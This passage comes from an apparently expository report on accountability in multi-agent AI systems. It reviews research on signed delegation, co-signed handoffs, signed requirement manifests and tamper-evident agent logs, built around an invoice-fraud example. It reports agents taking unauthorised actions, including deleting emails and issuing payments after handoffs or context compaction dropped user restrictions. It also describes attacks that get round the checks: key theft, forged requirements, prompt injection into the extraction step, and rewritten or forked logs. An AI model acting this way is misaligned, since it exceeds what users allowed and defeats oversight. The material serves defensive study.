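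The biggest weakness is that in version 0.1 the issuer's key signs every hop. Dalugoda concedes that a hop's signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent produced it. If the agents share the issuer's key, any of them could sign a false authorisation from the manager. If they have to ask the issuer to sign each hop, the chain is only the issuer's account of what they did. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2. In a related test, *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tried signed delegation over A2A in four configurations and found that a shared authorisation key did not preserve the origin of a request.

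Few agents cryptographically sign their requests yet. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found such signing in only one of 30 deployed systems, ChatGPT Agent.

### The Delegation Receipt Protocol

In the example above, the issuer signed for the manager. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, wants people to sign for themselves. Nelson distrusts the *operator*, the company that builds and deploys the agent. The operator's logs are often the only account of what a user allowed, even when the operator's conduct is in dispute.

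Suppose the company rents its invoice software from an outside operator. The operator shows the finance manager its instructions to the agents, the allowed and forbidden actions, and how long the authorisation lasts. The manager signs these with their own private key. The signed receipt goes into an append-only log, which returns a timestamp and a proof of inclusion, and no agent may act until that proof arrives.

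Before each action, software runs up to 15 checks. One hashes the operator's current instructions and compares the result with the hash the manager signed. If the telephone rule was in the instructions on Monday and the operator deleted it on Tuesday, the hashes would differ and the payment would stop.

Human Delegation Provenance works offline, but the person has to trust the issuer to describe their request correctly. The Delegation Receipt Protocol uses the user's own signature but needs a log. It also forbids ordinary language in the lists of allowed and denied actions, so a conditional rule like the manager's would most naturally go in the operator's instructions. The receipt can contain either the full instructions or only their hash. If it contains only the hash, somebody has to keep the text elsewhere.

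The public log can prove what the manager signed, but only the operator's own machines show what the operator later sent to the model. Nelson therefore goes too far in writing that anyone can use the log to prove a deviation from the instructions "without additional trust assumptions". A dishonest operator could give the old instructions to the checking software and new ones to the model. An optional measurement of the model and its prompt inside protected hardware would partly address this problem.

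The protocol is weaker on handoffs between agents. When an orchestrator delegates part of a job, the sub-agent gets a new receipt containing the ID of the orchestrator's receipt. The new receipt must allow strictly fewer actions and keep every prohibition. Neither the user nor the orchestrator has to sign it, and the verifier checks the orchestrator's signature only if there is one. A sub-agent could therefore write itself a narrower receipt, name the orchestrator's receipt as its parent and pass verification.

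The draft also requires the verifier to check the orchestrator's signature against the public key in the parent receipt. When the parent is the original receipt, that key belongs to the user. A verifier that followed the draft literally would reject a handoff that the orchestrator had signed with its own key and accept the same handoff with no signature.

### Who released it, and who asked for it

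In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (August 2026), Liu and Yu start from an investigation after something has gone wrong. They ask two questions that have to be answered separately: which organisation released a given output, and whether the organisation named as the parent authorised the handoff.

Suppose Alder Foods runs the orchestrator and the payment agent, and an outside firm, Birch Mail, runs the mail reader. When the mail reader finishes its summary, Birch's *runtime*, the software that hosts the agent and releases its output, hashes the exact text. Using a key that the model never holds, the runtime signs the hash together with Birch's name, an identifier for the running copy of the agent, the time and a single-use number. Alder can hash the summary it received and compare the result with the signed hash.

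This *output receipt* shows that Birch released the summary. For evidence that Alder had asked for it, Liu and Yu compare three ways of linking Birch's record to Alder's:

| Design | What the link contains | Who authorises the link |
|---|---|---|
| Signed list | A hash of Alder's record | Birch |
| Merkle variant | A Merkle root of all the records so far | Birch |
| Co-signed record | A hash of Alder's record and the full contents of Birch's | Alder and Birch |

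The Merkle variant allows short proofs about one selected ancestor, but an investigator who wants the whole chain gains little from it. In the co-signed design, both organisations sign the same data:

τ = (label, H(a), b)

Here a is Alder's record, H(a) is its hash and b is Birch's record before the two signatures go in. The label stops anyone from passing off the signatures as part of another protocol. Because b includes the hash of the output and the single-use number, Alder's signature applies only to this handoff.

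### What a thief can do with Birch's key

Suppose an attacker steals Birch's signing key and wants to make it look as if Alder commissioned a summary with the fraudulent account number. The attacker also has a copy of one of Alder's real records, perhaps from an earlier job.

With the signed list, the attacker writes a new record in Birch's name, includes the hash of Alder's record and signs with Birch's key. An investigator who checks it finds a valid signature from Birch and a hash that matches a genuine record from Alder, so the new record appears to show that Alder delegated a job it never delegated. The Merkle variant fails in the same way, because the attacker can compute the new root and sign that too.

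With the co-signed design, the investigator also looks for Alder's signature on τ. The attacker cannot create this signature without Alder's key, and cannot reuse one from an earlier handoff because that signature covers a different b. Liu and Yu prove that an attacker with only the child's key always succeeds against the signed list and the Merkle variant. Against the co-signed record, the attacker would have to forge a signature or find a hash collision, and has a negligible chance of doing either.

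They also work through other thefts:

| Stolen key | What the attacker tries | Signed list or Merkle variant | Co-signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's | Name Alder as the parent of a new job | Succeeds | Fails |
| Alder's | Change Alder's record after Birch has referred to it | Fails | Fails |
| One organisation's | Rewrite the later part of its own internal chain | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Both | Invent a handoff between them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

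This protection works only if Alder's signing service is online for every handoff to Birch and checks each request against the jobs that Alder gave out. If the service signed every request it received, a thief with Birch's key could get a signature just by asking.

Since τ contains a hash of Birch's output, Alder signs after Birch's agent has done the work. The signature therefore confirms a handoff, whereas a delegation receipt permits one in advance. If the mail reader had already emailed the fraudster, Alder's refusal to sign would come too late to stop the message.

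### Tests of the co-signed record

Liu and Yu first tested whether their software rejected damaged chains when all the keys were safe. They inserted records with no proper parent, removed records from the middle, moved records between chains and changed records that later ones already referred to. In some runs they also gave a parent too many children, which a verifier can detect only by counting them. The software rejected all 27,000 altered chains, across all three designs. Since Liu and Yu chose the alterations themselves, this mainly shows that their code implements the rules. If each record had its author's signature but no link to a parent, removing one from the middle would go undetected, because every remaining signature would still be valid.

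They then ran the co-signed design on three Amazon cloud servers in different data-centre zones. All 1,000 valid chains passed. Creating a record took an average of 3.7 milliseconds, and checking a chain took 5.0. These times exclude encrypted connections, key-management services and the model. The verifier rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key, and no record was created when the parent refused to sign.

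A live test added a small language model, running on the same computer, to write the output. One agent found another through A2A, and the second called a tool. All 30 tasks with co-signed records passed. When the experimenters made a false claim using only the child's key, the signed list accepted it but the co-signed design rejected it.

| Evidence | Average time per task | Size of evidence |
|---|---|---|
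| None | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes |
| Signed list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes |
| Co-signed record | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes |

The co-signed record added 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5%. The signed list requires less work but was slower, so variation in the model's speed probably accounts for part of both differences. Creating and checking the co-signed record took about 28 milliseconds. The three services represented separate organisations but ran on one machine, so two real companies would also have to wait for messages to cross the internet.

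### A copy on each side

A handoff record signed by both parties is also harder to hide if each keeps a copy. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to bills for language model use. In the services it covers, a user's harness sends requests to a broker, which passes them to a company that runs the model. A dishonest broker might bill for one call twice and omit another, even though every receipt on the bill is genuine.

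In Du and colleagues' TokenProv protocol, the sender signs a commitment to the contents of each handoff, and the receiver countersigns both the commitment and the signature. Each handoff to the model provider also includes a hash of the earlier handoff to the broker. Both sides must keep a copy, much as US securities rules require both brokers to report an order that one routes to the other. Either side can give its copy directly to an auditor, who checks that every handoff the provider accepted has exactly one receipt. If the provider's copy of a handoff has no matching receipt, the broker left out a call.

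Du and colleagues tested this with an attacker who could re-sign the harness's and the broker's records, and in some attacks the provider's too. The attacker had up to 16 attempts in each of 100 episodes and learned after each one which check had failed. A log of individually signed records accepted the first attack in all 100 episodes, while TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts. A signed log that also checked countersigned handoffs and looked for missing receipts did as well as TokenProv. The improvement in this test therefore came from those checks, not from TokenProv's more elaborate proofs about the model's computation.

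The test assumed that somebody had kept the genuine handoffs. If nobody submits a copy, the auditor has nothing to compare the bill with.

TokenProv also reports all the parties whose misconduct would fit the evidence, so the auditor doesn't have to name a single culprit. When Du and colleagues tampered with a handoff, these were the harness, the broker and the provider, so the auditor could clear only the user.

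### What valid signatures leave open

A second signature adds no protection if every party to a handoff colludes. In the TokenProv tests, when the broker and the provider conspired, the harness's copy exposed them in all 500 trials. But when the harness and the broker conspired to hide a call, or all three invented a consistent story, the auditor accepted all 500 trials of each kind.

The original invoice case has a similar problem, even without a conspiracy. All three agents belong to the same company, so if it has one signing key, it could rewrite and re-sign every handoff between them. Co-signing helps only when a handoff is between organisations with separate keys.

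Liu and Yu also assume an honest runtime. If Birch's runtime releases one summary and signs the hash of another, the receipt will not match what Alder received, and Alder can reject it. But if an intruder in the runtime replaces the agent's text before signing, the receipt will be valid, and the mail reader will appear to have written something it didn't.

The verifier also keeps a list of approved organisations and their public keys, much as a web browser keeps a list of authorities it trusts. Someone must decide who can join the list, because otherwise a fraudster could register as "Alder Foods Ltd" and co-sign handoffs under that name. Liu and Yu leave it to whoever runs the system to decide who can join and how to replace old keys safely.

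Even with honest parties and safe keys, signatures would not have prevented the $48,000 loss. Birch's runtime would have signed the summary that omitted the telephone rule, and Alder's signing service would have confirmed that Alder had asked Birch to read the email. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, argues that to settle a dispute in which agents blame each other, an investigator needs both a signed ledger and a way to verify how an agent produced its output, for example by rerunning it on the recorded inputs. In this case, comparing the summary with the manager's request before signing would have been enough to catch the omission.

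## Signing the content of a handoff: the requirement-manifest experiment

Signed delegation chains do not stop an agent from leaving an instruction out of a summary, as the sub-agent did with the telephone rule. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often this happens, and one tested signing the instructions themselves.

### How instructions disappear without an attacker

A summary tends to keep what the next agent needs to continue. A missing account number would cause an error or a question because the payment agent can't order a transfer without it, but nobody notices a missing telephone rule because the transfer can be ordered anyway. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift".

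In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared how well facts and limits on their use survive a handoff. They wrote 36 workplace scenarios, in areas such as scheduling and customer support. Models summarised a conversation for another agent, and a judge scored how well the information survived, from 1 (verbatim) to 0 (missing). Limits on how the next agent could use a fact scored about 0.80 in open-ended summaries and 0.57 when the summary had to fit into 25 words. The facts themselves stayed close to 1.

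Dividing a job among agents creates more places for this to happen. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, had agents check bank customers for money-laundering risk in 100 variants of five cases. In most of them, an agent could discover a fact that required the bank to act or forbade it to, such as a hidden owner. Li and Wang then looked at whether the fact reached the agent that had to decide. These are the facts lost, out of those found, in the cases where a divided system had to carry the fact across two handoffs:

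| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in a single loop | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |
| Three agents in a fixed sequence | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The zeros follow from the design, since a single loop has no handoff where facts could be lost. The 85% comes from 26 facts and one older model, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 94%. Both models were also poor at the job, and handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish. Still, the errors matched the missing facts. A lost warning led the deciding agent to miss a risk, and lost exonerating evidence led it to report an innocent customer, so in both cases the agent that broke the policy had never received the relevant fact.

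Every agent in this test had the full policy in its prompt, so the handoffs lost facts but not rules. To apply the telephone rule, an agent also has to know that the account is new. A payment agent that received only "account ending 9035" would have no reason to phone anyone, even if it knew the rule.

Better models may not solve the problem, despite the gap between the two models. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserves some actions for later approval. In one, which is close to the invoice case, the agents validate supplier payments and prepare a batch but must not issue anything until the user approves. Across eight multi-agent arrangements, GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or lost the restriction in 44.7% of tasks, and 92% of these losses occurred at the first handoff. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano weakened or lost it in 1.2% of tasks.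 A language model judged the losses, and agreed with people on 91% of a sample.

Sol rarely took a reserved action when a restriction was missing. The system took one in 1.0% of tasks when Sol filled every role in a hierarchy, compared with 24.9% when Sol gave the orders and Nano carried them out. A company that uses an expensive orchestrator with cheap sub-agents could therefore test each model alone, find both fairly safe, and still get unauthorised payments.

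### What compaction drops

An agent can also lose instructions while working alone, when its harness compacts a long prompt. The 17% retention figure that Shah and Kathrotia cite comes from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). To build their test suite, ConPACT, the researchers put one instruction, such as a ban on sending emails, in the user's first message and followed it with at least 100,000 tokens of other material. They applied eight compaction set-ups to three kinds of work and checked whether the instruction was still there.

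Results varied widely around this average. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions in long research tasks but only 6.7% in long chats. Two of the eight set-ups don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes words that a small model classifies as dispensable. Both kept almost none of the instructions. Without them, the average is about 23%.

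In a separate test of the effect on behaviour, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of such sessions fell to 13, so restoring a lost rule does not guarantee that an agent will follow it.

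More capable models also drop instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 left an average of 0.51 of the three rules out of each compaction summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to state constraints that should persist. The losses accumulate because each summary builds on the one before. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth.

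They also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Compaction kept 81% of them overall, but it dropped 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those about what to build. An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its files, but the telephone rule, which is an instruction about how to work, may exist only in the prompt.

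Two studies support keeping the user's instructions separate from the agents' summaries, in a form that no agent along the way can reword. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy out any standing instructions and append the list to every summary, which preserved 90% to 95% of them. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing the user's restrictions. Checking each action against a policy derived from the original request reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and changed the completion rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. When the agents instead passed the policy down the delegation chain and could narrow it at each handoff, they narrowed it so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the job required.

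### The signed requirement manifest

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested a handoff of this kind. They generated 48 small tasks about IT access, finance approvals and supplier onboarding. Each task has three settings to decide, and its request mixes two mandatory requirements with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looks like a rule. Only the orchestrator reads the request. Two workers propose values for their own settings, and a *merger* agent makes the final decision. Every setting is a small whole number, so code can check exactly whether a decision breaks a requirement.

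They compared four main forms of handoff:

| Handoff | What the orchestrator writes | Check on the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | A summary in plain language | None |
| Structured | Requirements and preferences in fixed fields | None, or a language model in one variant |
| Unsigned manifest | Verbatim quotes, each with a condition | Code |
| Signed manifest | The same, with a signature added by code | Code, which first checks the signature |

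The signed version works as follows:

1. The orchestrator copies each requirement word for word from the request and adds a condition that code can evaluate.
2. The harness drops any entry whose quote does not appear in the request or whose condition it cannot read.
3. The harness adds a task ID and a single-use number, then signs the whole list with a key that no model ever sees.
4. Code on the receiving side checks the signature. If it does not match, the job stops before any worker starts.
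5. Code tests the merger's decision against every condition. If one fails, the merger gets a single chance to correct the decision, and after that the system refuses to act.

The reported runs used one secret key to both make and check the signatures, so an outside auditor could not have verified them independently. Chen and colleagues later re-signed all 832 stored manifests with proper digital signatures, and every check gave the same result as before.

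For the invoice case, the entry for the telephone rule might look like this, in their format and with invented names for the settings:

```
{
  "id": "M1",
  "source_quote": "If the bank details have changed,
                   telephone the supplier first.",
  "predicate": {
    "op": "implies",
    "if": { "op": "and", "args": [
      { "op": "eq", "variable": "bank_details_changed", "value": 1 },
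      { "op": "eq", "variable": "send_payment", "value": 1 } ] },
    "then":
      { "op": "eq", "variable": "supplier_confirmed", "value": 1 }
  },
  "settings_mentioned": ["bank_details_changed",
                         "send_payment", "supplier_confirmed"]
}
```

If the bank details have changed and the payment is about to go out, the condition requires the supplier to have confirmed them. Suppose the sub-agent forwards this manifest along with its faulty summary. The payment agent proposes to send the money with `bank_details_changed` at 1 and `supplier_confirmed` at 0. The condition is false, so the code blocks the transfer, even though the summary never mentioned a telephone call.

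This depends on where the values come from. In the experiment, the agents choose every setting, so the code has no outside facts to check. In a real payment, software would have to set `bank_details_changed` by comparing account 9035 with the supplier's file, and `supplier_confirmed` from a record of the call. If the payment agent set both values itself, a single wrong value could satisfy the condition.

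### What the signature added

Chen and colleagues ran 1,440 jobs with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They recorded an *unsafe commit* whenever the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements. They tried three kinds of attack after the orchestrator had written the handoff. They either altered a requirement on its way to the other agents, falsely told a worker that the user had revised it, or told the merger to treat it as optional. Across the three attacks, unsafe commits fell from 69.4% with structured handoffs to 9.0% with signed manifests.

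The separate results show which part of the design was responsible:

| Unsafe commits, Qwen3-8B | Structured | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Requirement altered on the way | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Worker told of a false revision | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Merger told the rule is optional | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The results for the signed and unsigned manifests differ in only one row, the one with a forged requirement. The code enforced the forged requirement when the manifest was unsigned, but detected the forgery and stopped when it was signed, as any working signature scheme guarantees. The rest of the improvement came from writing the requirements as conditions and having code check them. Structuring the handoff without these checks helped little. In runs without an attacker, free-text handoffs led to unsafe commits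 62.5% of the time, only slightly more often than structured ones.

Most of the prevented errors became refusals. Without an attacker, the system completed 43.8% of jobs correctly with either a structured handoff or a signed manifest, but with the manifest it declined to act in another 39.6%. When someone altered a requirement, it declined in 97.9% of runs. For a $48,000 transfer, a refusal is usually better than an error, because a person can investigate a refusal but may not be able to recover the money. A company that processes thousands of invoices a day would need people to handle the refusals.

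Signed manifests are also hard to use with software that shortens messages, because any rewording breaks the signature. When a harmless relay compressed the handoffs in the test, the receiver rejected only 2.1% of signed manifests, though the relay had instructions to preserve the format.

Chen and colleagues also compared the code with a language model that received the same manifest and proposed decision. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement during the second and third attacks, the code caught 78.7% and the model 59.0%. The code raised far fewer false alarms. Its misses came from faulty manifests. When the researchers replaced the orchestrator's manifest with a perfect one, unsafe commits fell to zero in every condition, and correct completions without an attacker rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. Qwen3-8B's most common extraction error was turning a preference into a requirement, which it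 did in 54 of 139 entries.

### Models that did better without a manifest

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on 36 of the tasks with two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. The signature again stopped every altered requirement. Otherwise the manifest didn't help:

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commits, no attacker: structured | 56.2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
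| Unsafe commits, no attacker: signed | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Correct completions, no attacker: structured | 43.8% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Correct completions, no attacker: signed | 43.8% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| Unsafe commits, requirement altered: structured | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Unsafe commits, requirement altered: signed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These two models already followed structured handoffs well, so the code had few errors to catch. The manifest also introduced new errors, because the code enforced requirements that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. The increase in unsafe commits is only three runs out of 36 for each model and could be chance. The loss of completed work is larger. In 8 of the 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest. The harness rejected every entry in five and could not read the output in the other three. The formatting problem may be easy to fix, so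 the figure reflects this implementation more than manifests in general.

With gpt-oss-20b, the model checker did not reduce unsafe commits when the requirements had been altered. The rate stayed at 83.3%, the same as with no checker, because the checker compared the decision with the forged requirement. Chen and colleagues did not test any flagship model. A strong model that rarely breaks a clear requirement would probably gain little from a manifest except protection against tampering, which matters most when the handoff passes through another company's systems.

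### A valid signature on the wrong instruction

A manifest can have a valid signature and still not match what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding one line of hostile text to the material the orchestrator reads before extracting the requirements. With signed manifests, unsafe commits rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b.

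All these unsafe commits came from manifests that were already wrong when the harness signed them. Requiring verbatim quotes didn't prevent this, because the hostile line had become part of the source text. Wang, Goyal and colleagues saw a similar effect without signatures. A machine-readable list of who could see each fact reduced leaks to 0 of 48 outputs, but when they corrupted the list, 44 of 48 leaked.

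In the invoice case, the order of events offers some protection because the manager makes the request before anyone opens the fraudster's email. Shah and Kathrotia recommend extracting the user's constraints from trusted messages before any outside content enters the prompt. If the orchestrator does this, the email cannot affect the manifest. The protection disappears if the manager forwards the email and writes "please deal with this", because the request and the hostile text then arrive together.

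### Checking the manifest before signing it

Chen and colleagues propose a set of checks, called PSE, between extraction and signing. Ordinary code compares the manifest with the request and blocks signing if it finds a problem. It checks that each entry quotes the user's own text, that the quoted sentence expresses an obligation, and that exceptions remain attached to the rules they modify. It also looks for sentences in the request that express an obligation but have no valid entry in the manifest.

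Applying the checks to 240 recorded runs eliminated all the unsafe commits that followed the hostile line, in all three models. The search for missing obligations would have been enough by itself, since it flagged all 76 of these commits. But the checks also blocked signing for many requests that contained no attack: 45.8% with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b.

The percentages make these refusals look more harmful than they were. Only five of the 34 refusals across the three models prevented a correct decision. In 16 others, the system would have gone on to make an unsafe commit, and in the remaining 13 it would have failed or declined to act anyway.

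The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score against the attack is a best case. The checks recognise an obligation by words such as "must", "never" and "only", and the researchers took their list of words that cancel an obligation partly from the attacks themselves. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knew the lists could avoid them.

The checks are fragile even without an attacker. The manager's sentence, "If the bank details have changed, telephone the supplier first", is clear to a person but contains none of the listed obligation words. The checks would therefore reject a correct entry for the telephone rule, and would not detect the omission if the orchestrator left the rule out. PSE also recommends showing the extracted requirements to the user before signing if an action is irreversible. This would suit a bank transfer, but nobody has tested this part yet.

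### Three copies of the same instruction

Since neither a signature nor a pre-signing check can guarantee a correct manifest, an investigator needs to be able to compare it with what came before and after. This requires three things in the handoff record: the original request, the version that the orchestrator extracted from it, and what the receiver got. For the telephone rule, they distinguish four histories:

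| Original request | Extracted version | What the payment agent got | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Rule | Rule | The payment agent had the rule and broke it |
| Rule | Rule | No rule | Something removed the rule on the way |
| Rule | No rule | No rule | The orchestrator failed to extract the rule |
| No rule | No rule | No rule | The manager never gave the rule |

Each copy distinguishes two rows that would otherwise look the same. Without the extracted version, for example, nobody could tell whether the rule disappeared before or after signing.

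The received copy has to include the whole prompt, not just the manifest. In the attack that told a worker of a false revision, the manifest arrived intact with the misleading text next to it. PSE would also put a hash of the original request, the name and version of the extracting software, and the results of the checks in the signed manifest. An auditor could then rerun the checks later, provided someone had kept the request.

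## Tamper-evident logs and a second writer: the Agent Flight Recorder and Hearsay experiments

Comparing three copies of the telephone rule helps an investigator only if nobody has changed them since the payment and they were accurate when written. Computer scientists have worked on the first condition since the 1990s and have good solutions. Accuracy is harder to ensure, because the harness that runs an agent usually also writes its record.

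### Protecting entries from a later break-in

Suppose an intruder takes over the payment agent's server at 10:00, about a quarter of an hour after the transfer. If the server protects its log with a single key, the intruder can steal the key, rewrite the entries from 09:46 and make them look valid. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described *forward integrity*, a property under which entries from before a break-in stay protected after it. A server can achieve this by changing its key after every entry:

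kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

The server uses key kᵢ to compute a check code for entry i, hashes kᵢ to get the next key, and then erases kᵢ. Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash function, so the key the intruder finds at 10:00 doesn't reveal the one from 09:46. A trusted party with a copy of the first key can calculate all the others and check every code.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a method for untrusted machines that needs little computation and also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries. Entries written after 10:00 have no such protection, because the intruder controls what goes into them. Changing keys also doesn't protect against whoever holds the first key. In the invoice case, that would probably be the company.

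In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach considered a log keeper that turns dishonest at some unknown time. Their *history tree* is a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive. The keeper can use it to prove that an entry is in the log and that today's log still begins with everything in yesterday's. Their software handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second. The proofs are useful only if someone other than the keeper saves yesterday's root hash and asks for them.

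*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) deals with systems that span several organisations. Every machine keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives. If a fault affects a correct machine, PeerReview eventually traces it to the faulty one, and false accusations against a correct machine can always be disproved. PeerReview finds faults by comparing each machine with a reference program, which works only if a correct machine always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Language models often don't, but the agents that send and receive a message could still both record it.

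### What the Agent Flight Recorder stores

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, applied tamper-evident logging to agents. Their software intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields. In version A of the invoice case, where the sub-agent drops the telephone rule, the event for the bank transfer might contain these invented values:

| Field | What it contains | Entry for the transfer |
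|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Send $48,000 to account ending 9035 |
| Policy evaluation | Automatic checks, their verdicts and the policy version | Within payment limit: allow; version 12 |
| Human approval | The approver, the text on the screen and the time | Finance manager; "Pay supplier $48,000?"; 09:46:30 |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The full transfer order |
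| Effects | The response, or what changed | Accepted, reference 77120 |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the material used; test or live system | Sub-agent's summary, 5d20; live |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | Agent 83fa, bank tool 19c6 |
| Delegation provenance | The requester, the matching event in its log and the authority given | Sub-agent, event e417; may request payments |

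The approval field would show that the manager never saw the account number, whereas Shah and Kathrotia's format would not show this. The delegation field contains the hash of a specific event in another agent's log, which Sharif's draft does not require. An investigator could follow these hashes from the transfer to the sub-agent's log, then to the orchestrator's log, where the execution field would contain the task with the telephone rule. No separate field lists the rules still in force, so software could not easily detect the omission of the telephone rule as it happened.

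Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. Without logged reasoning, METR could not have classified the attackers' motives in the Hugging Face incident.

The fields also make the log easier to search. In a staged attack, searching the text of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while searching the policy field returned only the relevant event. The researchers chose the attack and the questions. They also replayed five real coding runs to measure delays, but those runs contained no delegations or approvals, so the delegation field still needs to be tested on real handoffs.

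### Editing, deleting, reordering and forking

The recorder protects its events in three layers:

1. A hash chain links each event to the previous one.
2. After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over the batch, with root Mₜ.
3. It combines this root with the value for the previous batch, Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), and publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can feasibly rewrite. Publishing a fingerprint outside the log in this way is called *anchoring*.

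Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. They edited entries, deleted them or changed their order. They also *forked* the log by recording a second history with the same beginning, as a dishonest operator might do to show different versions to different auditors. These are the attacks detected, out of ten of each kind:

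| | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deletion | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordering | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Untouched logs caused no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle trees caught these changes because the recorder had stored the batch's hashes when it closed the batch. But 10,000 events fill exactly 100 batches, so the last event in this test was always in a closed batch. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would lack this protection. A payment is likely to be among the last things an agent does.

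Each attack was tried only ten times, but the results follow from the design and would hardly vary with more attempts, so they mainly confirm that the code works. The bottom row matters most in a dispute with the log's owner, because both branches of a fork are valid hash chains and only the published values show which came first.

### Rebuilding a chain without an entry

A log keeper who deletes an entry doesn't have to leave a gap. Suppose the payment agent had noticed that the account was new, and somebody at the company wants to hide this:

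| Original log | Fingerprint | Rebuilt log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary received | a31c | 1. Summary received | a31c |
| 2. Agent notes that the account is new | 60fe | 2. Approval requested | d482 |
| 3. Approval requested | 1b77 | 3. Manager approves | 0e6a |
| 4. Manager approves | c905 | 4. Transfer sent | 97f3 |
| 5. Transfer sent | 48bd | | |

The company deletes the second entry and recalculates the later fingerprints, so the rebuilt chain passes every check.

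To prevent this, a *witness* outside the company's control has to periodically store the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. Suppose it stored "5 entries, 48bd" at 09:50. The log may have hundreds of entries by the time an auditor arrives, but the auditor knows from the count to recalculate the chain up to the fifth entry and compare the result with 48bd. In the rebuilt log, the fifth entry records a later event, so the fingerprints differ. If the log has only four entries, the count shows that at least one is missing.

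The witness can't show that an entry is missing if the company removed it before 09:50 or never wrote it. Between visits, the company can therefore still rewrite any entries added since the last one.

The same limitation applies to halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash chain of an agent's actions. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that an operator could delete a whole day's records and re-seal the chain, and that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to a customer. PyPI's *halo-record*, the project's page in the Python package registry, says any party can verify, without trusting whoever produced the log, that nobody altered it, which is too strong a claim for a chain with no witness. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service.

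### Choosing a witness

Bindschaedler and colleagues used a blockchain as their witness. They measured how much computation 100 anchors needed on a test network and estimated the price of anchoring 100,000 events:

| Events per batch | Window at one event a second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
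| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures depend on assumed fees, but the cost ratio between batch sizes does not. A typical event took 48 microseconds to record and 512 bytes to store, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in an ordinary log. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close the batch and sign the anchor.

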